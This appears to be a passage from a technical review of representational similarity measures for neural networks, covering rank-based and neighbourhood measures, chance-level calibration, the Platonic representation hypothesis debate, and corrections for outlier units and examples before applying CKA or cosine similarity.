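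This error applies only to the score on a particular set of examples. A new set of examples from the same source would give a somewhat different score, and checking more triplets from the old set doesn't reduce that difference. With 10,000 examples, the bounds put TSI within 0.024 of its long-run value with 95% probability, and QSI within 0.027. With 1,000 examples, the margins are 0.074 and 0.086. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors are usually smaller. Still, a TSI of 0.57 from 1,000 examples would be hard to distinguish from 0.5 using the bound alone.

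### Ranking only the nearest neighbour

TSI treats all distances alike, but a researcher may care most about which examples are close together. The information imbalance focuses on nearest neighbours. For each example, it finds the nearest neighbour in representation $A$ and that neighbour's rank by distance in representation $B$. The score is the average rank multiplied by $2/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of examples. It is near 0 if neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and near 1 if $A$ provides no information about $B$. With 1,000 examples and an average rank of 50, the score is 0.10.

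Swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the score. If $A$ contains everything in $B$ plus extra detail, $A$ can predict neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ can predict neighbours in $A$. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use a closely related measure based on the entropy of these ranks, meaning how widely they are spread. They can calculate it exactly in simple linear networks, so they can check their estimates against theory.

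### What ranks discard

The main objection to ranking distances is that it discards their sizes, which also matter. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that the full set of distances, measured after equalising the noise in all directions, captures the information available to any linear readout. The farther apart two groups of examples are, the easier they are to separate under noise. If the gap between them halves but the ranking of the distances stays the same, the network is less able to tell them apart, yet a rank-based score is still 1.

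Soares and colleagues reply that the order of the distances largely determines the geometry. A set of 1,000 examples gives about 499 million triplet comparisons, while only 768,000 numbers specify the positions of those examples in a layer of 768 units. They cite Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014), who proved that, under suitable conditions, the comparisons determine the arrangement completely as the number of examples grows, apart from rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale.

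This reply has two limitations. The theorem applies only to perfect agreement, so it doesn't imply that two representations with a TSI of 0.95 have nearly the same geometry. It also describes the limit as the number of examples grows, but many comparisons use about as many units as examples, and the order can then leave much of the geometry undetermined.

The second limit appears when we add 1,000 units to a representation of 1,000 examples, one for each example. Each new unit has the same positive value $h$ for its own example and 0 for all others. Every squared distance between two examples grows by $2h^2$, so the order of the distances doesn't change. TSI, QSI and RSA with Spearman's correlation between the original and extended representations are therefore all exactly 1 for any value of $h$.

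Let $h^2$ be ten times the average squared length of the original vectors, and suppose the original variance is spread evenly over 25 directions. The extra units then account for 91% of the variance. Linear CKA between the old and new representations is about 0.63, and Procrustes similarity is about 0.34. The perfect rank-based scores are appropriate if the extra units are noise, but they miss most of the difference if the network uses information in those units to recognise individual examples.

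The original case for ranks is also weaker for artificial networks than for brains. Nili and colleagues wanted to allow for an unknown, possibly nonlinear relationship between neural activity and the recorded signal. Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, so they have no such distortion to correct. Their main reason to rank the distances is resistance to extreme examples, which they have to weigh against losing information about the sizes of the distances.

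## Neighbourhood overlap

Neighbourhood measures list only the nearest neighbours of each example in both representations, then score how well the two lists agree. Lists based on Euclidean distance are robust to a far-away example and to a single outlier unit, but lists based on inner products are much more fragile. Neither kind captures how whole clusters are arranged.

### Comparing neighbour lists

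Let $N_X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ examples closest to example $i$ in $X$, leaving out $i$ itself, and let $N_Y(i)$ be the same for $Y$. Mutual kNN overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Jaccard similarity divides the same count by the number of distinct examples across the two lists, $|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|$. If $k=10$ and the lists share five neighbours, the overlap is 5/10 = 0.5. The lists contain 15 distinct examples, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/15 = 0.33. For a single example with overlap $m$, Jaccard similarity is $m/(2-m)$, so each value can be calculated from the other, and Jaccard similarity is lower except when both are 0 or 1.

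Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, include Jaccard similarity and two neighbourhood measures that use more than membership of the lists. The first is rank similarity, which also scores the order within each list. A shared neighbour with rank $r$ in one list and $s$ in the other adds

$$\frac{2}{(1+|r-s|)(r+s)}$$

to the sum, which is then divided by its largest possible value. The top places count most. With $k=10$, swapping the two nearest neighbours lowers rank similarity from 1 to 0.72, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.96. Overlap and Jaccard similarity stay at 1 in both cases.

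The other measure, second-order cosine similarity, comes from research on how word meanings change over time. For each example, it computes the cosine similarities between the example and all of its nearest neighbours in $X$ or $Y$, once using $X$ and once using $Y$. The score is the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Like ordinary cosine similarity, it can be distorted by an outlier unit with a large mean. If such a unit lifts every cosine to between 0.75 and 0.85, both vectors are nearly constant and their cosine is at least 0.99, whatever the neighbours are. Centring removes this problem.

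CKNNA combines neighbour lists with CKA. It keeps the inner products between neighbours and sets all the others to zero. Let $M_X$ be a table with a 1 where example $j$ is on the list of example $i$ in $X$ and 0 elsewhere, let $M_Y$ be the same for $Y$, and let $A$ have a 1 only where both do. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, and leaving out a centring step,

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\langle A\odot K_X,\;A\odot K_Y\rangle}{\lVert M_X\odot K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert M_Y\odot K_Y\rVert_F}.$$

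*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this definition. Soares and colleagues also use the shared table $A$ in the denominator, which can change the score greatly. Suppose half of all neighbours match and every inner product between neighbours has the same value. The first formula gives about 0.5, because unmatched neighbours still count in the denominator, while the second gives about 1, because it drops them. A reported CKNNA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the formula is given with it.

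### The chance level

Two unrelated representations still share some neighbours by accident. Each of the other $n-1$ examples is equally likely to be on a given list, so two independent lists of length $k$ have $k^2/(n-1)$ neighbours in common on average. Dividing by $k$ gives an expected overlap of

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 examples and $k=10$, the expected neighbourhood overlap between unrelated representations is just under 0.01, regardless of the number of units. In contrast, the standard CKA estimator gives about 0.80 for unrelated noise with 4,096 units and the same number of examples.

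The overlap between unrelated representations also varies little by chance. If the examples' neighbour lists varied independently, it would typically differ from 0.01 by only about 0.001. An overlap of 0.02 would then be clear evidence of a relationship, but not of strong agreement, since 98% of the neighbours would still differ.

Cycle-kNN, a related measure, has a higher chance level than mutual kNN overlap. It counts an example $i$ as a match if at least one of $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in $Y$ has $i$ among its own $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$. Because one such neighbour is enough, unrelated representations score about 0.09 with 1,024 examples and $k=10$, although Gröger and colleagues describe cycle-kNN as the stricter of the two measures. A representation compared with itself can score below 1, because an isolated example may not be among the nearest neighbours of any other example.

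### Why a far-away example does little harm

In the moved-example case, one of 10,000 examples has moved very far away. With Euclidean distance and $k=10$, it drops out of the neighbour lists it used to be on. An example is on ten lists on average, and each of these loses one of its ten neighbours. The moved example's own list may change completely. Together, these changes are equivalent to replacing two full lists out of 10,000, so the overlap is about 0.9998 however far away the example moves, while linear CKA can fall to 0.0005. If 2% of the examples move away separately, the overlap is still about 0.96.

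This protection disappears when inner products define the neighbours. An inner product grows with the length of both vectors, so an example with a huge norm has a large positive inner product with every example that points even slightly in its direction. It becomes a hub, appearing on many other examples' neighbour lists. Roughly half the examples have a positive inner product with it if the activations are centred, and nearly all do if the activations share a large mean in its direction.

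A single hub can take only one place on each list, so with $k=10$ it lowers the overlap by at most about 0.1. The score collapses when enough hubs exist to fill the lists. This explains why mutual kNN overlap and CKNNA fell to nearly 0 when Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the examples. Moving 2% of 10,000 images creates 200 outliers. About 100 of these have a positive inner product with any given image, and its list has only ten places. When Soares and colleagues repeated the test with Euclidean distance, both scores stayed close to 1.

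Scaling every activation vector to length 1 before the neighbour search also prevents any example from having an unusually large norm. The squared Euclidean distance between two scaled vectors is 2 minus twice their inner product, so ranking neighbours by Euclidean distance or by inner product gives the same lists.

Even Euclidean distance gives no general guarantee of robustness to outliers, as Soares and colleagues point out. The harmful outliers here are those at the centre of the data. If the variance is spread evenly over several hundred directions, two typical examples are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the centre, so an example at the centre is the nearest neighbour of almost every other example. Moving ten of 10,000 examples there would fill the lists of ten nearest neighbours and reduce the overlap to nearly 0. Linear CKA would stay at about 0.999, and the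 Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) at 0.997 or above.

### Why a shared outlier unit has little influence

In the shared-unit case, the one shared outlier unit is enough to give a linear CKA of 0.990 and scores of around 0.9 on measures that rank all the distances.

The neighbour lists depend on much finer differences. To be among an example's ten nearest neighbours out of 10,000, a candidate must have a similar value on the shared unit, but thousands of candidates do. The hundred unrelated directions determine which of these are nearest, and the result differs between the representations. The overlap is therefore above chance but still close to 0. The shared unit would determine the lists alone only if its variance were so large that the unrelated directions could not reorder even examples with nearly identical values on it.

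In the noise case, the ten shared directions separate near neighbours by much more than the 990 weak directions can shift them, so most neighbours stay the same and the overlap is close to 1. Mutual kNN overlap therefore scores both cases correctly, giving a low score in the shared-unit case and a high one in the noise case. No fixed weighting by variance does both.

The favourable result depends on how weak the noise is. If the weak directions had a singular value of 1 instead of 0.1, linear CKA would still be 0.990. But the 990 small random contributions would together be large enough to determine many of the neighbours on the lists, and the overlap would drop sharply. Neighbour lists are sensitive to anything that changes short distances, including noise that hardly affects the overall shape of the data.

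### Two blind spots

Soares and colleagues construct two cases that show what the lists don't capture. Both use tight, well-separated clusters, here with 11 examples each and $k=10$, so every example's list consists of the other ten members of its cluster.

The first example shuffles the positions inside one of two clusters. This changes which points in the cluster are closest to each other, but each point's neighbour list still has the same ten members. Mutual kNN overlap is therefore exactly 1 and, like CKA, does not detect the shuffle. Rank similarity can fall because it depends on the order of the neighbours. A smaller $k$ would also reveal the change.

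In the second example, cluster C lies fairly close to cluster A, and cluster B is very far from both. C then moves as a block until it is as close to B as it used to be to A. If A were animals, B vehicles and C birds, the birds would now be near the vehicles instead of the animals. Every point's nearest-neighbour list is unchanged, so mutual kNN overlap and CKNNA are both 1.

The other measures do better here. Nearly all the variance lies along the line from A to B. The clusters' positions along that line, in units of the long distance, have changed from 0, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1. The squared correlation between these two patterns is 0.25, so linear CKA falls to about that value. TSI falls to 0.76 or less, because every comparison that involves one example from each cluster has reversed. A perfect TSI requires the lists to agree at every value of $k$, and here they disagree once $k$ exceeds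 10.

### Choosing k and the number of examples

Most of the studies discussed here use $k=10$. A larger $k$ captures coarser structure and is less sensitive to small disturbances, but it also raises the score expected by chance. At $k=n-1$, every list contains all the other examples, so any two representations score 1.

The meaning of $k$ depends on the number of examples, $n$. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 examples, but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. If two representations match in broad similarity but not in fine detail, their overlap will fall as examples are added with $k$ fixed, even though neither network has changed. Scores are comparable only if $k$ and $n$ are the same. Increasing $k$ in proportion to $n$ keeps both the chance level and the scale of the neighbourhood roughly constant.

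The same effect biases the score when researchers save memory by averaging it over small batches. In a random batch of 1,000 from a set of 10,000, an example's ten nearest neighbours come from roughly its 100 nearest in the full set, so the batched score at $k=10$ resembles the full score at $k=100$. Soares and colleagues found that the errors of batched mutual kNN overlap and CKNNA levelled off as they added batches, which is consistent with this kind of bias. Sampling examples at random but searching for their neighbours in the full set avoids the bias.

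### Calibrating against shuffled examples

Since chance levels differ so much between measures, Gröger and colleagues propose one correction for all of them.

1. Compute the score for the real pairing of examples.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input is paired with the wrong activations, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the real and shuffled scores and find the value $\tau$ at their 95th percentile.
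4. Report

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Calibration sets any score at or below $\tau$ to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. A CKA of 0.85 with $\tau = 0.80$ becomes 0.25, and a mutual kNN overlap of 0.15 with $\tau = 0.012$ becomes 0.14. The raw CKA score was much higher than the raw overlap only because most of it was due to chance.

The correction also matters when representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of examples, the standard estimate of linear CKA tends to 1 as the layers become wider, however weak the true similarity. This happens because independent examples are nearly at right angles in a very wide space, so both matrices of inner products approach the same diagonal matrix.

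Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above a typical one. Correcting each comparison separately doesn't remove this inflation. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all layers of the second model, take the maximum score over all pairs of layers, and build $\tau$ from these maxima.

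The calculation takes fairly little compute for neighbour lists, because shuffling only relabels them. With 200 shuffles, it took 52 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card, compared with 20 milliseconds for linear CKA. The test assumes that the examples are interchangeable. If the data contain groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffling has to preserve that grouping.

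Calibration doesn't protect against outliers. In the shared-unit case, shuffling breaks the match on the outlier unit, so the shuffled CKA scores are close to 0 and the calibrated score is still about 0.99.

### Do large models converge?

The current dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis depends almost entirely on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence included mutual kNN overlap between vision and language models, which rose with the capability of the language model.

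Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with calibration. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their accompanying texts, and reported each pair's best score over all combinations of layers. Bigger models are both wider and deeper, so both kinds of inflation could look like convergence. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

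| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend persists for the neighbourhood measures but weakens greatly for the others. Linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45, so its result alone would be ambiguous. The unbiased estimator's result is clearer because that estimator already corrects for width, so its fall from 0.65 to about 0 probably reflects the search over layers.

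These correlations measure how steadily a score rises with capability, not how high it is. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. CKA therefore indicates that vision and language models share some large-scale structure, but after calibration there is little sign that this shared structure grows with capability.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this convergence on shared local neighbourhoods the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. To support the claim about closeness, they use a version of CKA that replaces inner products with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two examples. With $\sigma=0.1$, the similarity between most pairs of models was no longer distinguishable from chance.

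That evidence is weak because such a narrow setting leaves almost nothing to compare. For two examples at distance 1, the formula gives $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. If most distances are about that large, the matrix is close to diagonal for any representation, real or shuffled. Consistent with this, the raw scores were near 1. At $\sigma=0.5$ and above, similarity was significant again but showed no clear upward trend for the largest models.

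*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing mutual kNN overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual kNN overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why one trend survives and the other doesn't. The paper therefore sets up four measures, one for each combination of scope (local or global) and distance sizes (ignored or included).

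Their global measure that ignores distances uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the examples. One way to build the tree is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any link between examples that are already connected. The tree for $n$ examples has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of these links that the two representations' trees have in common. Unlike the neighbour lists, the tree always includes links between clusters.

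To include distances, You and colleagues keep the same neighbours or links but give each shared one a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X-\log \tilde d_Y|}{t}\right).$$

Here $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are its lengths in the two representations, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that representation. A smaller tolerance $t$ makes the comparison stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at $t=1$, 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and almost 0 at $t=0.01$.

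They used the same 1,024 examples, number of model pairs and calibration, with 500 shuffles. They also clipped extreme activations and scaled every vector to length 1 before searching for neighbours, so large-norm hubs cannot explain their results, and outlier units are unlikely to.

Both measures that ignore distances were significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, and both generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. Adding distances lowered both scores by similar amounts.

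| Tolerance $t$ | Neighbour lists, share of score kept | Spanning tree, share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because no weight can exceed 1. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales as the tolerance became stricter, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

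The results at the looser tolerances suggest that distances in the two models differ moderately. Keeping 86% of the score at $t=1$ corresponds to a typical difference in length of around 15%. This could mean that the models' distances roughly match, or only that distances between neighbours vary little in such wide representations. The near-total loss of score at $t=0.01$ shows that the distances don't match to within about 1%, which is unsurprising for an image model and a text model.

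Their case for global convergence is weaker, because a spanning tree consists largely of local links. The tree includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it, so a high correlation with mutual kNN overlap is unsurprising. In the example where cluster C moves from A to B, 30 of the tree's 32 links are inside clusters, so its score stays at 0.94 or above while linear CKA falls to 0.25. TSI would be a more demanding test of global agreement. Like the tree score, it does not depend on the sizes of distances, but it drops to 0.76 or less in the same example.

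## Correcting the data or the kernel before applying CKA or cosine

A researcher can also keep CKA or cosine similarity and change its input. The usual corrections rescale units, remove directions, scale down examples with large norms or clip extreme values, and each suits a different kind of outlier. None gives the right answer in all three test cases, and some delete structure that the two representations share.

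### Four corrections

Standardising gives every unit a variance of 1, so it affects outlier units much as ranking the examples within each unit does. If each direction lies along its own unit, linear CKA falls from 0.990 to about 0.01 in the shared-unit case. It also falls to 0.01 in the noise case, because standardising enlarges the weak units too. If the outlier direction is spread evenly over many units, their variances are already equal and CKA stays at 0.990.

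Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed all-but-the-top, a correction for word vectors that subtracts the mean and then removes the top few principal directions rather than individual units. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), they found that these directions encoded how common a word is, not what it means. Mu and Viswanath suggested removing about one direction per hundred units. In the shared-unit case, this rule removes one direction, so the outlier disappears and CKA drops to about 0, whether or not the outlier is spread over many units. In the noise case, which has 1,000 units, the rule removes exactly the ten directions that the two representations share, so only noise remains.

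Scaling each example to unit length remedies outlier examples, since all examples then have the same length. It leaves cosine similarity unchanged, because cosine already divides by the lengths. It does little about an outlier unit. With Gaussian activations, CKA in the shared-unit case falls only to about 0.96.

Clipping replaces every value beyond a threshold with the threshold. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of absolute values, then scales the clipped vectors to unit length and computes CKA. In the shared-unit case, clipping at that level cuts the outlier unit's variance from 100 times that of an ordinary unit to about four times, and lowers CKA to about 0.14.

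The table gives linear CKA after each correction, assuming Gaussian activations and leaving out chance overlap. The moved-example column assumes 25 units of equal variance.

| Correction | Shared-unit case | Same, outlier spread over all units | Moved-example case | Noise case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0005 | 0.999999 |
| Standardise units | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0005 to 0.96 | 0.01 |
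| Remove top directions | 0 | 0 | about 0.96 | 0 |
| Scale examples to unit length | 0.96 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Clip at the 95th percentile | 0.14 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.17 |

Standardising gives a range of scores in the moved-example case because the result depends on the direction of the move. If the example moves along a single unit, standardising compresses the other examples' values on that unit only, and the other 24 units still match. If it moves along all 25 units, standardising compresses the other examples' values on every unit, and the score doesn't recover.

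The order of centering and scaling can matter as much as the choice of correction. Suppose 1% of the examples, such as the first token of every text, lie 1,000 times as far from the origin as a typical example, all in the same direction. Subtracting the mean shifts the other examples by ten typical distances the opposite way, so they now point in nearly the same direction as each other. If the researcher then scales every example to unit length, the outliers still account for about 80% of the variance. If the researcher scales first, they account for about 1%, provided the ordinary examples have no large mean of their own.

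### Rogue dimensions in four language models

Timkey and van Schijndel applied these corrections to the transformer language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers of 768 units, using an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia. They measured how much each unit contributed to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens.

They also checked whether a few units determine which pairs score higher. They removed the top units, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table shows the results for the final layer of each transformer, with two older sets of word vectors for comparison.

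| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Top unit's share of it | Variation explained without the top unit | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

In XLNet's final layer, cosine similarity depends almost entirely on one of the 768 units. The dominant units responded mainly to full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

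To see whether the models depend on these units, Timkey and van Schijndel set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's predicted words. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the units that dominated cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a unit's influence on cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Still, zeroing a dominant unit often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

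They then tested whether corrections bring cosine closer to human judgement. They used four standard datasets in which people rated how similar or related two words are, with 4,577 pairs in all. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. The score was the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings.

- Standardising worked best. It improved agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.
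- Removing the mean and the top seven directions generally helped, but agreement stayed poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing just one direction worked better in RoBERTa. No number of directions helped significantly in GPT-2's final layer.
- Subtracting only the mean gave large gains in most models. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units have very high variance as well as a large mean.
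- Spearman's correlation between the two vectors improved agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising or removing directions.

After correction, cosine agreed with human ratings as well in the later layers as in the middle ones, or better. This contradicts the common view that the final layers lose word meaning. Uncorrected cosine had suggested such a loss because it agreed less and less with the ratings towards the end of each network.

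The improvement from standardising is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the excess variance in these models is concentrated in individual units. But the test compares words within one model, so it doesn't show that standardising activations gives a better CKA between two models, where scaling up low-variance units could add mismatched noise to both representations.

### Tests on later models

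The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) applied the same standardisation to several BERT-type models and LLaMA2, and compared the ranking of cosine scores before and after. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.86 to 0.98, so standardising changed little. The exception was LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences, with a correlation of 0.65. Among six recent large models, *Kronecker Embeddings* found about 60 times more anisotropy (a tendency of vectors to crowd into a few directions) in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most affected model.

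The broadest test of direction removal, in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), covers 19 text encoders with up to 7 billion parameters and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. In nine of the encoders, a single unit held more than 1% of the variance. For these nine, removing one direction raised cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. For the other ten, whose variance was evenly spread, removing ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the top directions carried useful information.

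Parupudi found that before any directions were removed, the best alternative measures, mostly rank-based, beat cosine by 0.055 on the nine affected encoders. Removing the top ten directions cut that lead by 87%, while removing ten random directions as a control cut it by only 10%. So the lead comes from the dominant directions, although removing them also removes whatever else they encode. Scaling every vector to unit length changed the lead by less than 0.001.

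A model's training is an imperfect guide to whether its representations need correcting. E5-Mistral had a dominant unit despite being trained for cosine comparison, and multilingual BERT had none without such training. The largest unit's share of the variance is easy to measure and was a good predictor of how much better the alternatives did, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Parupudi also cites earlier evidence that deleting outlier units from BERT itself harms the model, so the network may still need a unit that distorts a comparison.

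*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with every layer of Qwen3-4B. CKA averaged 0.98 across a large block of middle layers and varied too little to show which layers correspond. A few units with massive activations dominated the scores. Leaving those units out brought the best-matching layers closer to equal relative depth, though some middle layers of the larger model were still not the best match for any layer of the smaller one. It also lowered the cosine between the two models' activations, taken after a fixed projection to a common width, from 0.88 to 0.29.

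Whitening, the first step of CCA, works even if the dominant direction is spread over many units. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it reduced the average cosine between random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven embedding models. But a low average cosine doesn't mean the remaining differences are informative. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening made every tested model worse on a large benchmark of embedding tasks, while correcting a single direction gave small, reliable gains in models with a large mean vector. For linear CKA, full whitening turns the score into the mean squared canonical correlation, so the noise case falls to 0.01 again.

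A correction can also raise scores. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and multimodal models with up to 4 billion parameters. Subtracting the mean and then scaling to unit length increased mutual kNN overlap for every pair, and they report the same trend for CKA. Linear CKA already subtracts the mean, so its increase must come from the scaling. They take the higher scores as a sign that the correction removes quirks of individual models, which is plausible. But a higher score alone isn't evidence that a correction is accurate, because in the shared-unit case an accurate correction must lower the score.

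Preprocessing matters for other measures too, and two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in this step score differently on benchmarks.

### RBF kernels

A researcher can change the kernel instead of the activations. The kernel is the table of similarities between examples that CKA compares. Linear CKA fills this table with inner products, which have no upper limit. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which Gröger and colleagues used in their test of convergence, replaces them with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two examples' activations. These values lie between 0 and 1. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two examples stop counting as similar.

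A distant example has a similarity of nearly 0 to the others and 1 to itself, however far away it is. With the kernel bandwidth $\sigma$ set to the median distance between examples, CKA stays above 0.999 in the moved-example case.

This protection depends on the bandwidth. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem by Alvarez (2022) that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as $\sigma$ grows. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the distance to the outlier, the outlier has nearly the same influence as in linear CKA. A bandwidth based on the median distance barely changes as the outlier moves away, but one based on the largest or mean squared distance grows, which weakens the protection.

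The RBF kernel is also much less robust to a group of outliers that move together. They stay similar to one another but lose all similarity to the other examples, which creates a strong contrast between two blocks of the similarity table. Suppose the variance is spread over 25 directions, $\sigma$ is the median distance, and the group had no common direction before it moved. RBF CKA then falls to about 0.97 if 1% of the examples move far away together, and to about 0.4 if 10% do.

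The RBF kernel also does not help against an outlier unit, because the unit dominates the distances before the kernel takes their exponential. In the shared-unit case, RBF CKA with the median bandwidth is still about 0.97.

### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

Islam and colleagues restrict the kernel to nearby examples. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), uses the kernel from UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

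1. For each example $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours and the distance $\rho_i$ to the closest one.
2. Give each neighbour $j$ the similarity $\exp(-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $d_{ij}$ is its distance from $i$. All other examples get 0.
3. Choose each $\sigma_i$ so that the similarities in row $i$ add up to the same constant $D$.
4. Subtract each row's mean and take the cosine between the two tables.

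Since every row has the same sum, subtracting the row means changes each inner product by exactly $D^2$:

$$\mathrm{MKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle-D^2}{\sqrt{(\lVert K\rVert_F^2-D^2)(\lVert L\rVert_F^2-D^2)}}.$$

For unrelated representations, $\langle K,L\rangle$ is about $D^2$ on average, so the expected score is about 0.

The fixed row sum limits each example's weight in its own row to at most $D$, and a distant example drops out of the other rows. MKA therefore resists a lone outlier for the same reason Euclidean neighbour lists do. It also adapts to local density, because $\sigma_i$ is larger where examples are sparse.

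Islam and colleagues compared MKA with RBF CKA and with kCKA, which applies an RBF kernel to nearest neighbours only. In one test, 500 points lay on five concentric rings, which collapsed together one at a time. RBF CKA with the median bandwidth failed to track the change. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every $k$ they tried, while kCKA did so only for small $k$.

Another test resembles the sliding cubes of Davari and colleagues. As two clouds of points moved apart, RBF CKA fell, even with a smaller bandwidth, while MKA and kCKA settled at a higher, constant level. Islam and colleagues count this as a success because the arrangement within each cloud is unchanged. A researcher who wants to know how far apart a network places two classes would disagree, because these scores don't reflect that distance.

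In heatmaps of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure (a group of near-identical layers) was clear under RBF CKA, fainter under kCKA and absent from the later layers under MKA. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a few dominant images produce the block.

On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for image models, RBF CKA was clearly the best for language models, and the local measures were about equal for graph networks. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that kCKA often does as well as MKA or better. Most of the benefit seems to come from restricting the kernel to neighbours, and the fixed row sums seem mainly to make the result less sensitive to $k$. None of these experiments includes an outlier unit.

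### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA, also called unbiased CKA, corrects for chance overlap, which inflates CKA in small samples. This inflation comes largely from the diagonals of the two kernels, which match even when the other entries don't. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) traces the method to Song and colleagues (2007).

The correction sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the numerator of CKA with

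$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The two factors in the denominator use the same formula, with $\tilde K$ or $\tilde L$ in both places. Unrelated representations then score about 0, and can come out slightly negative.

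Debiasing doesn't touch an outlier unit. The agreement in the shared-unit case is real agreement on one unit, so the score is still 0.990.

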